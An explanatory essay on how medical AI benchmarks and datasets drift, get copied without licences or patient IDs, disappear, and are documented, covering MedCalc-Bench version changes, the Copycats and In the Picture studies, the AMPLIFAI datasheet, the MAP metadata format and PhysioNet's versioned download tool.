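MedCalc-Bench's developers released versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025 and a successor, MedCalc-Bench-Verified, in December. In tests by Ye and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% on version 1.0 and 80.5% on version 1.2. Label correction explains only part of this gap, since version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test questions and annotations. The release notes were too brief to show how the developers had chosen the new questions or checked the labels.

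When Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026, it reported 54.4% for Sonnet 4.5 on MedCalc-Bench without naming the version. Ye and colleagues concluded that Anthropic had probably used version 1.0, although their own score on that version was eight points higher. A competing model that scored 75% on version 1.2 would seem to be about 20 points ahead of Sonnet 4.5, but it would be more than five points behind if both were scored on that version.

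A published result should give the benchmark version, any later label corrections, the number of questions scored, and preferably a checksum of the test file. "Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% on MedCalc-Bench v1.0, original labels, 1,047 questions, with Python" is enough for another team to find the right test. The old files must also remain available, so Ye and colleagues keep a copy of version 1.0 with their code.

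A second audit found that errors remained after the corrections. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, reviewed the code for all 55 of the benchmark's calculators and found more than 20 errors. In one calculator, a misspelled variable name removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it. Krohn-Grimberghe also gave GPT-5.2 the 198 questions from the Verified test that a weaker model had got wrong. GPT-5.2 missed 58, and Krohn-Grimberghe blamed the reference answers or the scoring for 19 of those misses.

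The audit also shows how easily a benchmark can end up with several versions. It reports that a model scored 81.5% when given the formulas, higher than all published results. But the audit used its own corrected code for some reference answers, and the earlier results came from several versions, which it describes as not directly comparable.

Some labels are correct at release but later become outdated. One MedCalc-Bench calculator converts opioid doses into the equivalent amount of morphine. Older US guidance multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, and current guidance multiplies them by 4.7. A patient on 80 mg a day therefore scores either 960 or 376. Some US states still use the older figure, so maintainers need to record which guideline each label follows as well as update the labels.

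### Copies that nobody corrects

A correction reaches users only if they download the maintained version. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) examined what happens to medical images on Kaggle and Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a dataset. They took the ten highest-ranked medical datasets on Papers with Code, a site that tracked dataset use, plus ten datasets of ordinary images and ten of text. For each, they recorded the original host, the licence and the other platforms that carried it. They also extracted the documentation through the platforms' own interfaces.

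Fewer than half of the ten medical datasets came with a licence, and a listed licence could be wrong. Papers with Code listed DRIVE, a set of eye images, under CC BY 4.0, but DRIVE's creators told the researchers that they had never specified a licence.

The team then traced copies of the skin images in the ISIC archive, which several competitions had used. The official competition datasets take up 38 GB. In May 2024, Kaggle had 640 datasets explicitly related to ISIC, which took up 2.35 TB, about 60 times as much. Hugging Face had 27 such datasets. Some of the Kaggle datasets were useful derivatives with cropped images or added outlines. But several popular versions, with about 13,000 downloads, did not name their source or licence.

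Other collections had also spread on Kaggle, which had 350 datasets related to BraTS, a brain tumour competition, and 24 related to INbreast, a set of mammograms. One dataset titled "ACDC lung" contained heart scans, probably because two unrelated competitions share the abbreviation.

Copies often lose the details that make a medical test valid. If an uploader keeps only the images and diagnoses, users cannot tell which images show the same patient, so they cannot keep that patient's images from being split between the training and test sets. *Copycats* does not count how many copies had lost patient IDs, because checking often requires downloading the whole dataset. Even among the ten original datasets, only six clearly identified the patient for each case.

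Copies also make removal requests less effective. If a patient asks the ISIC archive to delete a photograph, the archive can remove its own file but not the copies on Kaggle, whose uploaders may never hear of the request. Controlled access does not fully prevent copying. PhysioNet restricts the chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR to approved users, yet researchers found a dataset of that name on Hugging Face with no documentation.

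A year later, an overlapping team proposed a partial remedy in *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a living review, which its authors keep updating. The review's database links 16 chest X-ray and skin datasets to 24 later findings or additions, such as new labels or evidence that models rely on an irrelevant cue. Such information is easy to miss. For example, some of the makers of CheXpert, a large chest X-ray dataset, later wrote detailed documentation for it, but the dataset's page does not link to that documentation.

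The living review also needs upkeep, and its authors acknowledge that they cannot provide it forever. They ask other researchers to contribute, but nobody yet checks the contributions for accuracy.

The platforms had changed only modestly by 2025. Both supported a new standard format for describing datasets, but users often left the fields empty. Hugging Face showed each file's history but did not assign version numbers to datasets. *In the Picture* did not repeat the 2024 count, so it does not show whether unlabelled copies have become less common.

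### When the original disappears

When a benchmark's original source disappears, a copy may be all that remains. In the imaging competitions that Reinke and colleagues reviewed, 8% of the tasks with interpretable terms, or about 32, had a licence but their data were no longer available, and 3% of all tasks, or about 14, had a dead website. Some data became unavailable because the competition had ended or the platform had shut down. Reinke and colleagues also warn that access can be lost when the researcher who managed the data finishes a thesis and leaves.

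Competitions are especially vulnerable because most are short-lived. In the same study, 71% were new and only 6% had reached a fifth edition, so few organisers had a continuing reason to keep their website running.

Storage doesn't have to be expensive. *In the Picture* cites evidence that fewer than 10% of brain imaging datasets in large repositories are accessed after two years, and suggests moving the rest to slower, cheaper storage. For a benchmark, this would be much better than deletion, because a team checking an old score can wait a day for the files. Staff time is harder to reduce, because somebody still has to answer questions and correct labels.

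### What a datasheet records

A datasheet is a standard set of questions that a dataset's makers answer in prose. The questions cover why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is for, how they distribute it, and who will maintain it.

Kulkarni, Shah and colleagues published a full example in *AMPLIFAI* (August 2026). Their dataset has 590 CT examinations of the liver from four public sources, newly labelled by five radiologists and a trainee. The public part contains 531 training and 59 validation cases, and the organisers keep a private test set. The table gives their answers to the main questions about upkeep.

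| Question | Answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who maintains the dataset? | The University of Maryland Institute for Health Computing | For how long, and with what money |
| How can users make contact? | Email addresses for a named doctor and for the project | Nothing important |
| Does it have a DOI? | Distribution is through Hugging Face | Whether a DOI exists |
| Will it be updated? | Perhaps; corrections will appear on the competition website and Hugging Face | How often, who decides, and how versions will be numbered |
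| Will older versions remain supported? | No | How users will learn that a version is obsolete |
| Can others contribute? | No formal route, but they may get in touch | How the team would check a contribution |
| Can a patient be removed? | No, because the scans come from public sources | What happens if a source withdraws a scan |

The decision not to support older versions matters most to people who report scores. Each validation case is worth 1.7 percentage points, so correcting three labels could move a model's score by up to 5.1 points. If the old labels disappeared, nobody could tell whether a later difference in scores came from the model or the correction. Hugging Face's file history may preserve the old labels, but only if the team leaves it intact.

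The datasheet lists the funding for creating the dataset, including a 2026 pilot grant, but the standard datasheet questions don't cover who will pay for upkeep. It would be useful to add the date until which the institution promises to host the files.

A datasheet can also be inaccurate. Kulkarni and colleagues state in theirs that all the cases are complete, but their own figures show that 139 of the 590 lack the delayed scan, which is taken some time after the contrast dye is given. The team included these cases on purpose, but a user who read only the datasheet's answer about missing information would not expect any scans to be missing.

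### Documentation for software to read

Croissant, a format that Kaggle and Hugging Face support, describes a dataset in a machine-readable file. It records the dataset's name, licence and version, the location and checksum of each data file, and how the records are organised. A program can use this description to load the data or to reject a file that has changed. A datasheet, written in prose, is better suited to explaining things like why radiologists disagreed about a tumour.

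Neither format was designed mainly to trace scans through several rounds of reuse. Kirchhoff and colleagues, whose search for duplicate scans showed how widely public datasets overlap, therefore proposed MAP (Metadata for Aggregation and Provenance) in November 2026. A MAP file first identifies the collection, lists the datasets in it, and describes what its makers did to find and remove duplicates. Then, for each source dataset, it records whether the makers used all or part of it, what it was derived from, how they changed it, and its licence and citation.

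For AMPLIFAI, a MAP file would list the four sources and record that the team used only some cases from each, such as 306 of the 361 in the Chinese dataset PLC-CECT. It would also record that the team converted some files and aligned the scans. A developer whose model had trained on PLC-CECT would then know to check for overlap before testing on AMPLIFAI. Kirchhoff and colleagues provide a web form that creates the file.

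MAP depends on dataset makers knowing where their scans came from and reporting it honestly. It is too new to tell whether dataset makers will use it, but the empty fields on Kaggle and Hugging Face suggest that many will not unless a conference, journal or archive requires it.

### What conferences and journals require

Many publishers ask for some documentation. According to *Copycats*, machine learning and language-processing conferences had begun by 2024 to require checklists that typically cover a dataset's licence and documentation. The MICCAI conference, which hosts most imaging competitions, uses a structured form for them. Some journals require a data availability section.

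*BIAS* (2019), a reporting guideline for imaging competitions, asks organisers to name the licence, explain how to get the scoring code, disclose their funding, and state who had access to the test labels and when. These details help readers judge a competition when it is published, but reporting them does not oblige anyone to keep the data online afterwards.

The evidence that such rules improve sharing is mixed. *In the Picture* cites a review of 46 machine learning studies in cancer. Of these, 76% had a data availability statement, but only two studies shared their data. Many of the statements offered the data only on request.

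Requirements seem to work better when someone checks compliance. The editors of the *PLOS ONE* collection did this when authors offered data only on request. PhysioNet's editors can send a dataset back if its documentation is incomplete, and *Copycats* found that, of the medical data hosts it discussed, only PhysioNet consistently collected detailed documentation.

None of these examples measures whether a requirement led more people to reuse the data. *In the Picture* cites a finding that computer science papers with shared materials get about 75% more citations, but this too is only a correlation. A stronger test would compare how often researchers reused a conference's datasets before and after it introduced a requirement, using a similar conference without one as a control.

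### PhysioNet's download tool

Software can take over some of the work of checking versions. On November 7, 2026, PhysioNet released a free tool that finds and downloads its datasets. A user can name the version in the command, for example version 2.2 of the MIMIC-IV demonstration data. The tool resumes interrupted downloads and compares every file with the checksum PhysioNet published for it. If a team names the exact version in its evaluation script, another team that runs the script gets the same files or learns that something is wrong.

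The tool also works for controlled datasets once an approved user has signed in. Dataset makers can run a separate command before submission to check for missing documentation, duplicate files and possible patient identifiers.

A checksum confirms that a file matches the one PhysioNet published, but it can't detect a wrong diagnosis in the original. Identical files can also produce different results if the software changes. In version 5.0.0 of WFDB, PhysioNet's software for reading heart recordings and other signals, a function that measures the time between heartbeats now ignores labels that do not mark a beat, so the same recording can give different values than before. The release notes explain how to restore the old behaviour, but a team needs to know which version produced the original score.

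When maintainers correct a benchmark, they also need to find the results the correction affects. Since October 2026, PhysioNet's project pages have linked to weekly lists of papers that cite each dataset. The lists miss papers that use the data without citing it, and they combine all versions, so a maintainer would still have to read each paper to find out which version it used.

Even a well-established archive can struggle to keep up with demand. Staffing changes at PhysioNet delayed access applications in June, and in October it reported that growing demand had slowed its service and that it was moving to new infrastructure. It recommended downloading from Amazon's cloud when a free copy is available there.
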